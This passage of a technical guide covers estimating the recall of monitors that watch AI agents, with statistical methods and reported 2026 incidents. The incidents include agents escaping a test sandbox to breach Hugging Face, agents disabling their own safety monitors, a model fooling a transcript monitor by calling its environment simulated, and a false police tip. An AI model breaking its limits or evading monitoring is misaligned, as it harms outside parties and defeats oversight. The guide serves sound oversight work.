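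The gain depends on misbehaviour leaving such a record. If only half of the natural cases left one, the combined score would catch 53% of those and 16% of the others, or about 34% overall, hardly better than the monitor alone. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts, but not subtler ones such as deliberate underperformance. Collecting the records also takes engineering work, and they may contain private data that auditors would otherwise never see.

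Where motive matters, the team can rerun the task with parts of the prompt changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Their investigations cost $1 to $2 each, so investigating all 500 weekly alarms at that price would cost $500 to $1,000. But their prompts were mostly ordinary chats, and one investigation can involve 450 reruns (15 experiments with 30 responses each). For an agent task that runs for hours, the reruns would cost far more than the audit, so the method suits a few severe cases. They also tried three tools that describe a model's activations in words or labelled features. None helped an AI predictor judge which change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, so a team shouldn't expect such tools to replace the reruns.

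## What real incidents show about recall

A team learns about a real case of misbehaviour only if something reveals it, such as a monitor's alarm, a colleague's report or a complaint from someone the agent harmed. Unnoticed cases are missing from every count, so a team can't calculate recall on real traffic directly. The results companies have published about their own monitors are mostly counts of alarms, and estimating recall from them requires further assumptions.

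### Alarm counts from real traffic

By March 2026, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them due to the company's own red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers rarer and more serious cases such as coherent scheming.

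If the total was 20 million, 1,000 alerts is a rate of one in 20,000, which would give the organisation in the running example five such alerts a week, a hundredth of what its auditors can read. The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if recall at that level is high. If there were two such cases, a monitor with 80% recall would miss both only 4% of the time. With 10% recall, it would have a 5% chance of missing all of them even if there were 28.

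The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is the most useful of the March results for estimating recall, because it tests the monitor on cases that came from another source. The recall it supports depends on how many reports there were. With 95% confidence, five reports would support a recall of at least 55%, and 29 would support at least 90%. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice. OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses on open-ended real traffic.

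Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review a million coding tasks. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) attribute most of the flagged events to agents misinterpreting a request or being overeager to fulfil it, rather than to adversarial intent. The three measures they track are recall, coverage and response time, but the announcement gives no figure for recall.

The mix of causes among flagged events may differ from the mix among all misbehaviour. If overeager and deliberately concealed misbehaviour were equally common, and the monitor caught 80% of the overeager cases and 20% of the concealed ones, four fifths of the real cases it flagged would be overeager.

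Comparing flags between models has a similar weakness. OpenAI presents the halved rate of severe flags for GPT-6 Astra as a sign of better alignment, but Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor, as The Stack reported. The expected number of real cases flagged is prevalence times recall times the number of tasks, so it would halve if recall halved while the model misbehaved just as often. OpenAI's separate alignment tests also favour Astra, so at least part of the drop probably reflects better behaviour.

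A monitor can't catch misbehaviour in traffic it doesn't check. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that a later outside review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. A monitor with 80% recall on the traffic it checks has 72% recall overall if it checks 90% of the traffic and misbehaviour is equally common in the rest.

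The same article reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic, including the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic sampled each run independently at that rate, it had a 1.4% chance of reviewing at least one of the seven, however good the monitor was.

### Replays of past incidents

After an incident, a developer can test whether its newer monitors would have caught it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a test on a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused internal access after the model acted outside its permissions, then added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. It put the model back into a small set of environments where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned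 actions, and OpenAI judged all of those they missed to be low in severity.

One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop, but it timed out before it could run. An auditor who graded potential harm might have rated it higher. OpenAI also warns that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. So a replay without an alarm may be a miss or contain no misbehaviour, and someone has to read it to find out.

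Scoring the original records avoids this problem, but it can't show how the agent would have reacted to an interruption. OpenAI used recorded activity for its replay of the July 2026 break-in, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Today, the expanded monitoring system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

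A replay like this is weaker evidence than a forward test, in which the developer freezes the monitor and then waits for new incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall specifically on the types of behaviour in the incident, for its review of the records. The same problem arises when a prompt's author reads the test cases. The incident also involved many agents but is a single family of cases, so catching it is little evidence of the monitor's recall on the next incident, which may look different.

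The replay also assumes that people would have acted on the alarm. OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running on these tests, but the company had received other warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed or didn't act on several of them. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An alert 30 hours before a breach won't prevent it if the responder reaches the same conclusion.

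A case from September is closer to a forward test, because OpenAI had built its expanded monitoring before the event happened. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one success, and the public might not have heard of a similar escape that the monitor missed.

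Anthropic tested several monitors on three of its own incidents, including some monitors it hadn't built in response to those incidents. The table shows how much each monitor flagged in each incident.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitor, built after the incidents | Caught reliably | Caught reliably | Caught reliably |
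| Classifiers for cyber misuse by users | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto-mode action classifier | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor that reads transcripts later | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions | Caught, but only after the model described the harm |

The live monitor's success on these three incidents is unsurprising because it blocks attempts to escape a test environment, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. Anthropic concluded that the auto-mode classifier would have stopped two of the three incidents and the offline monitor would have caught two, though not the same two. The exact 95% confidence interval for recall of two out of three is 9% to 99%.

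In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, and the offline monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. Inaccurate reasoning can therefore lower the score of real misbehaviour, as well as raise the score of harmless work.

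The misuse classifiers show why a replay needs a false-positive rate. They triggered near the start of every transcript, before the agent had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag too much. A monitor that flagged every cybersecurity test would catch all three incidents but wouldn't help anyone choose which tests to read. A fair replay sets the threshold on harmless runs of the same kind of task, then scores the incident.

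### Cases found late or rated too low

Some natural cases are discovered months after they happen. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and found incidents going back to April. The first search missed a group of transcripts, and a later search found another incident, from January.

| Case | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
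|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | Late July | About 3 months |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August or early September | About 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The false tip was one of several unintended actions on outside websites that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company considered their real-world impact minimal, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The tip concerned an unsolved homicide and went to police in Philadelphia, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the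 police system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts for serious break-ins before it found these milder cases. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding four out of four shows with 95% confidence only that recall is at least about 47%, and the people who designed the search already knew about the four. The milder cases don't contradict the search's result, because Anthropic rated them as much less severe.

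Delays in discovering cases make early recall figures too high. A monitor that has flagged 40 of 42 known cases appears to have a recall of 95%. If eight more cases that it missed in the same period surface over the next six months, its recall falls to 40 in 50, or 80%, although the monitor hasn't changed. A team should therefore date each recall figure and recalculate recall for old periods as new cases appear.

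A monitor can also flag a case at a level too low to prompt a quick response. Two of OpenAI's agents weakened or removed safety monitoring during ordinary coding work, in cases that The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* dates to 3 and 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that neither run stopped automatically and that OpenAI rated neither case P0, the highest severity level and the only one that pages its security team at once. Both cases count as misses for a system meant to page someone, even if a lower-level alert later brought them to an auditor. Recall therefore needs a separate figure for each alarm level.

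OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off. Any misbehaviour in that work would raise no alarm, and it would be missing from the list of known cases unless another source reported it.

Publicly disclosed incidents have been through a further selection. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This makes the disclosures more informative, but a team that tested its monitor on them would measure recall on unusual cases. For example, OpenAI would probably disclose a single case of an agent finding a new way to do damage, but might never disclose a hundred cases of agents overstating their test results.

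### Estimating the cases that nobody saw

A team with two separate sources of cases can estimate the total number of cases without waiting to find the rest. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For a monitor, the first catch is the alarms that auditors have confirmed, and the second is the cases that staff report.

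In the example above, suppose the monitor found 40 cases and staff reported 10, of which 8 were also among the monitor's 40.

| | Staff reported it | Staff didn't report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flagged it | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Monitor missed it | 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

The monitor caught 8 of the 10 cases in the staff's column. If the two sources are independent, it caught the same share of all cases, so its recall is 80% and the total is

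N = 40 × 10 / 8 = 50

The two sources together found 42 different cases, and an estimated 8 more were found by neither. The estimate is rough because it relies on only ten staff reports. The exact interval for 8 of 10 is 44% to 97%, so the total could be anywhere from the 42 already known to about 90.

The more serious problem is that high suspicion scores and complaints from colleagues are probably not independent. An agent that deletes a shared folder is likely to score high and annoy a colleague, whereas one that quietly invents a figure in a report may do neither. The next table gives the same counts for a population of 80 cases, half of them conspicuous and half quiet.

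| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Monitor flagged | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Staff reported | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A team that sees only the totals would again estimate 50 cases and a recall of 80%. The monitor's true recall is 40 of 80, or 50%, and 38 cases remain unknown instead of 8. The recall estimate is too high because nine of the ten staff reports are about conspicuous cases, which the monitor is good at catching.

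The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let r be the chance that the monitor flags a given case and s the chance that staff report it, and assume that the two sources act independently on any single case. The expected overlap is then the sum of r·s over all cases, and the expected number of staff reports is the sum of s. Dividing the first by the second gives

estimated recall ≈ average r + Cov(r, s) / average s

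where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the cases that the monitor catches easily are also those that staff tend to report. In the example, the average r is 0.5, the average s is 0.125 and the covariance is 0.0375, so the estimate is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%.

The covariance can also be negative. If staff mostly report damage that leaves little trace in the logs, the monitor will flag few of the reported cases and the method will underestimate recall. A positive covariance seems more likely for most agents, since both the monitor and the staff respond to obvious harm. OpenAI's result from March is an extreme example. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported, so the formula would put its recall at 100% regardless of how many quiet cases it had missed.

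Estimating each group separately removes the error in principle. The estimate for the conspicuous cases is 35 × 9 / 8, or about 39, which is close to the true 40. For the quiet cases, the formula divides by zero because there is no overlap. The team could conclude that it has little idea how many quiet cases there are, which is more useful than confidently reporting a total of 50.

The staff reports must also come from people who didn't learn of the case from the monitor. If four of the eight shared cases came from engineers who had seen the alert, only six reports are independent. The monitor flagged four of those six, so the recall estimate drops from 80% to 67%. Recording how each reporter learned of the case makes this correction possible. Outside victims can provide a third source. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own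 agents.

### Spectrum and verification bias

Doctors have long faced the same two difficulties with diagnostic tests. Spectrum bias arises when the patients in a study are sicker, or otherwise easier to diagnose, than those who will take the test in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), which tried to explain why many promising tests later disappointed. One of their examples was a test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood. An early study found raised levels in 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer, but the test did much worse in later studies that included people with less advanced disease.

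Lachs and colleagues (1992) measured the effect in a single set of patients, who all took the same quick urine test for infection. The test detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whose symptoms had already made infection likely, but 56% among the other 259. A hospital that had studied only the first group would have greatly overestimated the test's recall on the second.

Known natural cases of AI misbehaviour probably resemble the first group. The agents that broke into other companies' systems ran for many hours and left long records of what they did. A monitor's recall on such cases may be a poor guide to its recall on an agent that changes one number in a spreadsheet.

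Verification bias arises when the test result influences who gets a definitive diagnosis. In *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983), Begg and Greenes worked through a study of 650 patients who had a liver scan. Doctors confirmed or ruled out disease in only some of them, more often when the scan looked abnormal.

| Scan result | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | Never checked | Total |
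|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 231 | 32 | 166 | 429 |
| Normal | 27 | 54 | 140 | 221 |

Among the patients whom doctors had checked, 231 of the 258 who were ill had an abnormal scan, a recall of 90%. Begg and Greenes assumed that unchecked patients had the disease as often as checked patients with the same scan result. Of the checked patients with an abnormal scan, 88% were ill, so there would be about 377 ill patients among all 429 with that result. Of the checked patients with a normal scan, a third were ill, so there would be about 74 among all 221. The corrected recall is 377 in 451, or 84%.

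The correction is small because doctors had checked 37% of the patients with normal scans. Punglia and colleagues (2003) studied a prostate cancer blood test after which such checks were much rarer. Only 705 of the 6,691 men tested had a biopsy. After correcting for this, they estimated that the usual threshold would miss 82% of the cancers in men under 60. The same correction raised the test's AUROC in that group from 0.69 to 0.86, so verification bias had made the test seem worse at ranking patients.

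Verification is far more lopsided for AI monitors. If auditors read every alarm and nothing else, all the cases they confirm will have raised an alarm, so apparent recall will always be 100%. Begg and Greenes' method can't correct this, because it requires audits of at least some trajectories that raised no alarm. It also fails if people choose which of those trajectories to check for a reason connected with the misbehaviour. For example, if auditors read an unflagged trajectory only after a customer complains, misbehaviour will be far more common in the trajectories they read than in unflagged traffic as a whole.

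### Recall as a weighted sum

Different kinds of misbehaviour can have very different recall, so it helps to write overall recall as a sum over kinds:

R = Σ wₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the monitor's recall on kind k and wₖ is that kind's share of all natural misbehaviour, so the weights sum to 1. Staged tests can be used to estimate rₖ, subject to the doubts already described about whether staged cases resemble natural ones. They can't be used to estimate the weights, because the testers decide how many cases of each kind to produce.

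Suppose a monitor catches 85% of openly overeager actions, 55% of false reports about results and 30% of concealed misbehaviour. If the team doesn't know how common each kind is, R could be anywhere from 30% to 85%. Averaging the three figures gives 57%, but that assumes the three kinds are equally common.

Knowing the weights even roughly narrows the range. If at least half of all misbehaviour is overeager, the lowest possible recall is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 30%, or 57.5%. If the team can also argue that no more than a fifth is concealed, the lowest possible recall is 0.5 × 85% + 0.3 × 55% + 0.2 × 30%, or 65%. The highest possible recall stays at 85%, because all misbehaviour could still be overeager.

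Confirmed alarms contain some information about the weights, but the team has to correct them for the monitor's own recall. If the 40 cases that the monitor found include 34 overeager actions, 5 false reports and 1 concealed case, dividing each count by its recall gives an estimate of the true numbers:

34 / 0.85 + 5 / 0.55 + 1 / 0.30 = 40 + 9.1 + 3.3 = 52.4

Overall recall is then 40 / 52.4, or 76%. In general, if fₖ is the share of confirmed cases that belong to kind k,

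R = 1 / Σ(fₖ / rₖ)

The calculation is least reliable for the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor catches least often. A single concealed case among the alarms is consistent with an expected number as high as 5.6. At a recall of 30%, this would mean about 19 concealed cases instead of three, and overall recall would fall to about 66% (44.6 of 67.7). If the true recall on concealed cases were 10% instead of 30%, the one case would represent ten. A kind that the monitor never catches produces no alarms, so correcting the alarm counts cannot reveal it.

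Both the recall and the weight are unknown for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test. If such kinds make up a share q of all cases, and recall on the rest is R₀, overall recall lies between (1 − q)·R₀ and (1 − q)·R₀ + q. With q at 10% and R₀ at 76%, that is 68% to 78%. Even a developer with extensive tests can have a q above zero, since OpenAI's long-horizon model failed in internal use in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured.

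## Looking for misses below the threshold and revising it

A monitor's misses all lie among the trajectories that raised no alarm, so a team has to audit some of those trajectories to learn about them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reading more alarms can't replace this. Their paper is about filters that select documents for human review, but the argument also applies to monitors. Two organisations could have identical alarms and identical audit results, even if none of the 99,500 unflagged trajectories is bad in one and all of them are bad in the other. Auditors who read only alarms can't distinguish the two cases, so any upper bound on misses that holds in both must be at least 99,500.

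### The rule of three

If a share ε of the unflagged trajectories is bad, a random sample of n contains no bad trajectory with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest share that a clean sample still allows, with 95% confidence:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The table applies it to the running example, where the organisation holds back 100 audits a week for random checks and finds eight real cases a week among its alarms.

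| Clean random audits | Time needed | Misses a week still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 weeks | 990 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 300 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 30 | 21% |
| 30,000 | 6 years | 10 | 44% |
| 150,000 | 29 years | 2 | 80% |

Ten weeks of clean audits therefore provide almost no evidence about recall. To show that no more than one unflagged trajectory in 10,000 is bad, auditors would need about 30,000 clean audits, and by then the organisation would have replaced both the monitor and the agents several times.

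Choosing each trajectory based on what auditors have already read doesn't remove the problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of audits must still grow in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of unflagged trajectories and m is the number of misses to rule out. Over ten weeks the organisation has 995,000 unflagged trajectories. Ruling out 100 misses among them takes about 29,400 random audits. Any other valid method that succeeds at least 90% of the time when there are no misses would still need about 8,500 on average.

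### Checks of discarded documents in legal discovery

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to find relevant documents in a company's files during a lawsuit. They can sample the discarded documents to estimate the elusion, which is the share that is relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), many lawyers chose a sample of 2,399 documents because it estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In the running example, two percentage points is about 2,000 trajectories a week.

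*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately sampling can estimate recall. It argues that quoting a margin of error for the sample wrongly implies that the same margin applies to recall. Elusion, like accuracy, looks good whenever relevant items are rare. It is 0.002% for the monitor in the example, and would be only 0.01% for a monitor that never raised an alarm.

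Sampling works better in discovery because relevant documents are usually much more common than misbehaving trajectories. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter passes 30,000 of 100,000 sentences to reviewers. A random 300 of the other 70,000 contain nothing relevant, which limits the misses to 853. (This limit allows a 2.5% chance of error, so it is a little higher than the rule of three gives.) A random 500 of the 30,000 contain 100 relevant sentences, so the filter found at least 4,983 relevant sentences in total. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit on misses to 1,287, and two to 1,668.

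### Sampling just below the threshold

If the monitor ranks trajectories at all well, more of its misses will lie just below the threshold than at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the organisation audits 1,000 trajectories over ten weeks, all from the 2,000 a week that score just below the threshold. If the auditors find nothing, the rule of three puts the bad share of that band at no more than 0.3%, or about 6 misses a week. If the alarms include eight real cases a week, the monitor has caught at least 57% of the bad trajectories in its top 2,500. This estimate doesn't cover the other 97,500 trajectories a week, which remain unexamined.

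Such a band is also a better place to look for missed cases than unflagged traffic as a whole. In the invented mixture used earlier to show the effect of unfaithful reasoning, natural misbehaviour scored 2.5 on average and the threshold was 2.97, so the monitor missed about 6.8 of the ten bad trajectories each week. About three of these would fall in the band. A total of 1,000 audits over ten weeks would find 1.5 misses on average if confined to the band, and 0.07 if spread over all unflagged traffic.

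Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups and samples each at its own rate. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a language model that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its talks with firms. Only about 7% of paragraphs scored above 0.9, but these included most of the paragraphs about wages. The researchers divided the paragraphs into ten groups, drew 60 from each, and repeated this 1,000 times to compare it with ordinary random sampling. Both methods gave recall estimates close to the true 95% on average, but stratified sampling reduced their spread from 0.034 to 0.014.

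The scores that define the strata don't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes the method for platforms that must report on their moderation, notes that a person makes the final judgement on every sampled item. A poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it, as long as every stratum gets some audits. A team that audits only the band just below the threshold doesn't meet that condition.

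### Weighting the misses that auditors find

To estimate total misses from a stratified sample, count each miss in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If auditors read n of the N trajectories in a stratum and find k misses, the stratum contributes N·k/n to the total. With C confirmed cases among the alarms, the estimates are

misses = Σ Nₛkₛ/nₛ

recall = C / (C + misses)

The next table divides ten weeks of unflagged traffic into three strata. The organisation confirmed 80 cases among its alarms in that time. The last column gives the estimated recall if auditors find exactly one miss, in that stratum.

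| Stratum | Trajectories | Audits | Weight of one miss | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 a week just below the threshold | 20,000 | 600 | 33 | 71% |
| The next 17,500 a week | 175,000 | 300 | 583 | 12% |
| The lowest 80,000 a week | 800,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 1% |

If auditors find no misses, the estimated recall is 100%. The true recall in the example is 80%, with 20 misses in ten weeks, and no possible audit result gives an estimate very close to that. The estimated number of misses is right on average because rare, enormous overestimates balance frequent estimates of zero. A single miss among the 100 audits in the lowest stratum would be compatible with anything from about 200 to 44,000 misses there. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) adds that the recall estimate isn't right even on average, because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers.

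Allocating the audits differently reduces the variance, but not enough to make the estimate useful. For rare misses, the variance of the estimated total is roughly Σ NₛMₛ/nₛ, where Mₛ is the number of misses in the stratum. The best allocation gives each stratum audits in proportion to √(NₛMₛ). If 15 of the 20 misses were in the top stratum, 4 in the middle and 1 at the bottom, the three strata should get about 240, 367 and 393 audits. The bottom stratum gets the most, despite having only one miss, because it is so large. The standard deviation of the estimated total would be 72, compared with 104 for the allocation in the table and 141 for a simple random sample. Simple random sampling would need almost four times as many audits to match the best allocation, but a standard deviation of 72 is still much larger than the total of 20 being estimated.

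The best allocation also depends on the miss rates that the audits are meant to estimate. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proposes two ways to approximate that allocation, using only the classifier's outputs to form the strata.

Stratifying can weaken a guaranteed limit on total misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add up separate limits for the strata and divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. If all 1,000 audits in the table were clean, the limit under their method would be about 3,500 misses a week, nearly all of them in the lowest stratum. With a simple random sample of the same size, it would be 300. The organisation should therefore decide before it starts whether it wants an overall limit, a limit for one band or the best chance of finding cases.

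Some audits should go to low-scoring items, since a monitor may give low scores to an entire kind of misbehaviour. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) estimates how likely it is that the documents a search missed contain a topic absent from those it found, which depends mainly on recall. If a monitor with 80% recall missed cases independently, it would miss all three cases of some new fault less than 1% of the time. But misses of the same fault are rarely independent, so the monitor could miss all three even with 80% recall overall.

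### Correcting for auditors who miss cases

A clean audit may mean only that the auditor didn't recognise the misbehaviour. If auditors recognise at least a share s of bad trajectories, the limit on misses has to be divided by s:

limit ≈ 3 / (n·s)

The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had a sensitivity of 55%. At that sensitivity, 1,000 clean random audits would be consistent with up to about 540 misses a week instead of 300, and the limit for the band just below the threshold would rise from 6 to 11. People probably also find low-scoring misbehaviour harder to recognise, so a sensitivity measured on alarms may be too high for these audits.

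When auditors wrongly report benign trajectories as misbehaviour, the limit on misses remains valid, because these mistakes can only raise it. They distort a recall estimate more, because they also inflate the number of confirmed cases among the alarms. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore don't extend their recall calculation to fallible auditors without a further assumption about false positives. The simplest remedy is to have a second person check every confirmed case, since there are only about eight a week.

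If the team has no measured sensitivity, it should state the figure it assumed and show the results for other values. *READY or Not* (2026) did this for rules that decide which of an enterprise agent's cases go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 rules met the reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

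### Planting known cases

A team that mixes known cases into the audit queue as practice can also use them to measure its auditors' sensitivity. Airports do both with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the item, and the airport records their hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

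The insertions aren't always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. By their ratings, 34% had a visible fault or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% when the item lay among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the editing may score well without getting better at finding weapons. A planted trajectory has the same weakness if its misbehaviour doesn't fit the task around it.

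A planted case tests only the steps it passes through. If the team puts it straight into the audit queue, it tests the auditors and their procedure, but not the monitor. If the team adds it to ordinary traffic before the monitor scores it, it tests every step. Suppose the team adds 50 planted cases to ordinary traffic. The monitor flags 40, an automated filter discards two, and auditors recognise 26 of the remaining 38. The whole system has caught 52% of the planted cases, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 37% to 66%, although the monitor flagged 80%.

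Published figures usually cover the monitors but not the human review that follows. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person, since later filters can discard them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the share of planted flaws that escape both the monitors and the human reviewers. Besides airport screening, it cites clinical laboratories in the United States, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. It also warns that such tests probably overstate real performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

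Planted cases, like any other staged set, can't show how common natural misbehaviour is or reveal a kind that nobody thought to plant. The team also has to keep them out of its benign sample and its counts of real cases. Someone on the response team should know which cases are planted, because otherwise responders could stop a real training run over a planted breach.

### When to set the threshold again

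Five events should prompt a review of the threshold, but not all of them call for a new one.

| Event | Threshold | Recall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Set it again on that model's benign traffic | Collect new cases from the model |
| New monitor or prompt | Set it again on fresh benign scores | Rescore the cases that the prompt's author hasn't read |
| Shift in tasks | Set it again on the new mix | Add cases from the new tasks |
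| Full queue | Find the cause first | Check whether the extra alarms are real |
| Confirmed miss | Usually leave it alone | Record the case and search for similar ones |

Extending a monitor to more agents counts as a shift in tasks, so a false-positive rate from the old traffic may not hold for the new traffic. Anthropic, for example, expanded its offline monitoring after the cybersecurity incidents to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents.

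When the queue is full, raising the threshold until the alarms fit the budget is right if the extra alarms come from a harmless new tool, but wrong if they come from an incident. Reading a random 30 of the extra alarms takes five hours and usually shows which it is. An incident could badly overwhelm reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 after automated filtering and summarising. At that pace, 5,000 flags needing human review would take nearly two years to clear. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough.

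### After a dramatic miss

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database, and the monitor had given the trajectory a score of 1.5, below the threshold of 2.97. Managers will want a threshold that would have caught it. In the mixture used above, lowering the threshold to 1.5 would raise the monitor's recall on natural misbehaviour from 32% to 84%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 8.8%.

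The auditors would then receive about 8,850 alarms a week and could still read only 500. If they read them in order of arrival, they would reach about one alarm in 18 and find a real case roughly every two weeks, compared with three a week before the change. If they read the highest scores first, they would find the same three as before, and the new alarms would go unread. Either way, the organisation could say that its monitor would have flagged the deletion, but the auditors probably would not have read that alarm.

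One miss is also weak evidence that anything has changed. A monitor with 80% recall misses two of every ten bad trajectories, so the organisation in the running example should expect about a hundred misses a year, and the dramatic ones are the most likely to be discovered. The missed trajectory's score is more informative. A score of 7.3 against a threshold of 7.4 is an ordinary near miss, which the team would have caught with a few more audit hours. If the score was near the bottom of the scale, no threshold that fits the audit budget would have caught it, and the team would do better to build a detector for that kind of action and give it part of the false-alarm limit.

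The team should then run the new detector over old trajectories to look for similar cases. A large search is expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search after its cybersecurity incidents as one almost no other developer could carry out. A smaller organisation can limit the search to trajectories that used the same tool or permission.

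Once the team has used a miss to improve the monitor, that miss becomes a development case, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the same rule to random audits. If the team reads 1,000 unflagged trajectories, finds two misses and rewrites the prompt to catch them, it needs a fresh sample to bound the new monitor's misses. Even if the team learns only that the old monitor failed the audit, it learns something about where that monitor's misses lie. A team that expects several rounds should therefore hold back part of its sample or plan the sequence of tests in advance.

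### A template for reporting a threshold

GovAI recommends that companies report how much of their agents' output they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. The template below adds the figures needed to interpret the threshold. Its entries are invented to fit the running example.

| Item | Example entry |
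|---|---|
| Unit and period | One trajectory; ten weeks; 1,000,000 trajectories |
| Coverage | All coding and research agents; mail agents not monitored |
| Monitor | Model version and prompt, both frozen before the benign sample was scored |
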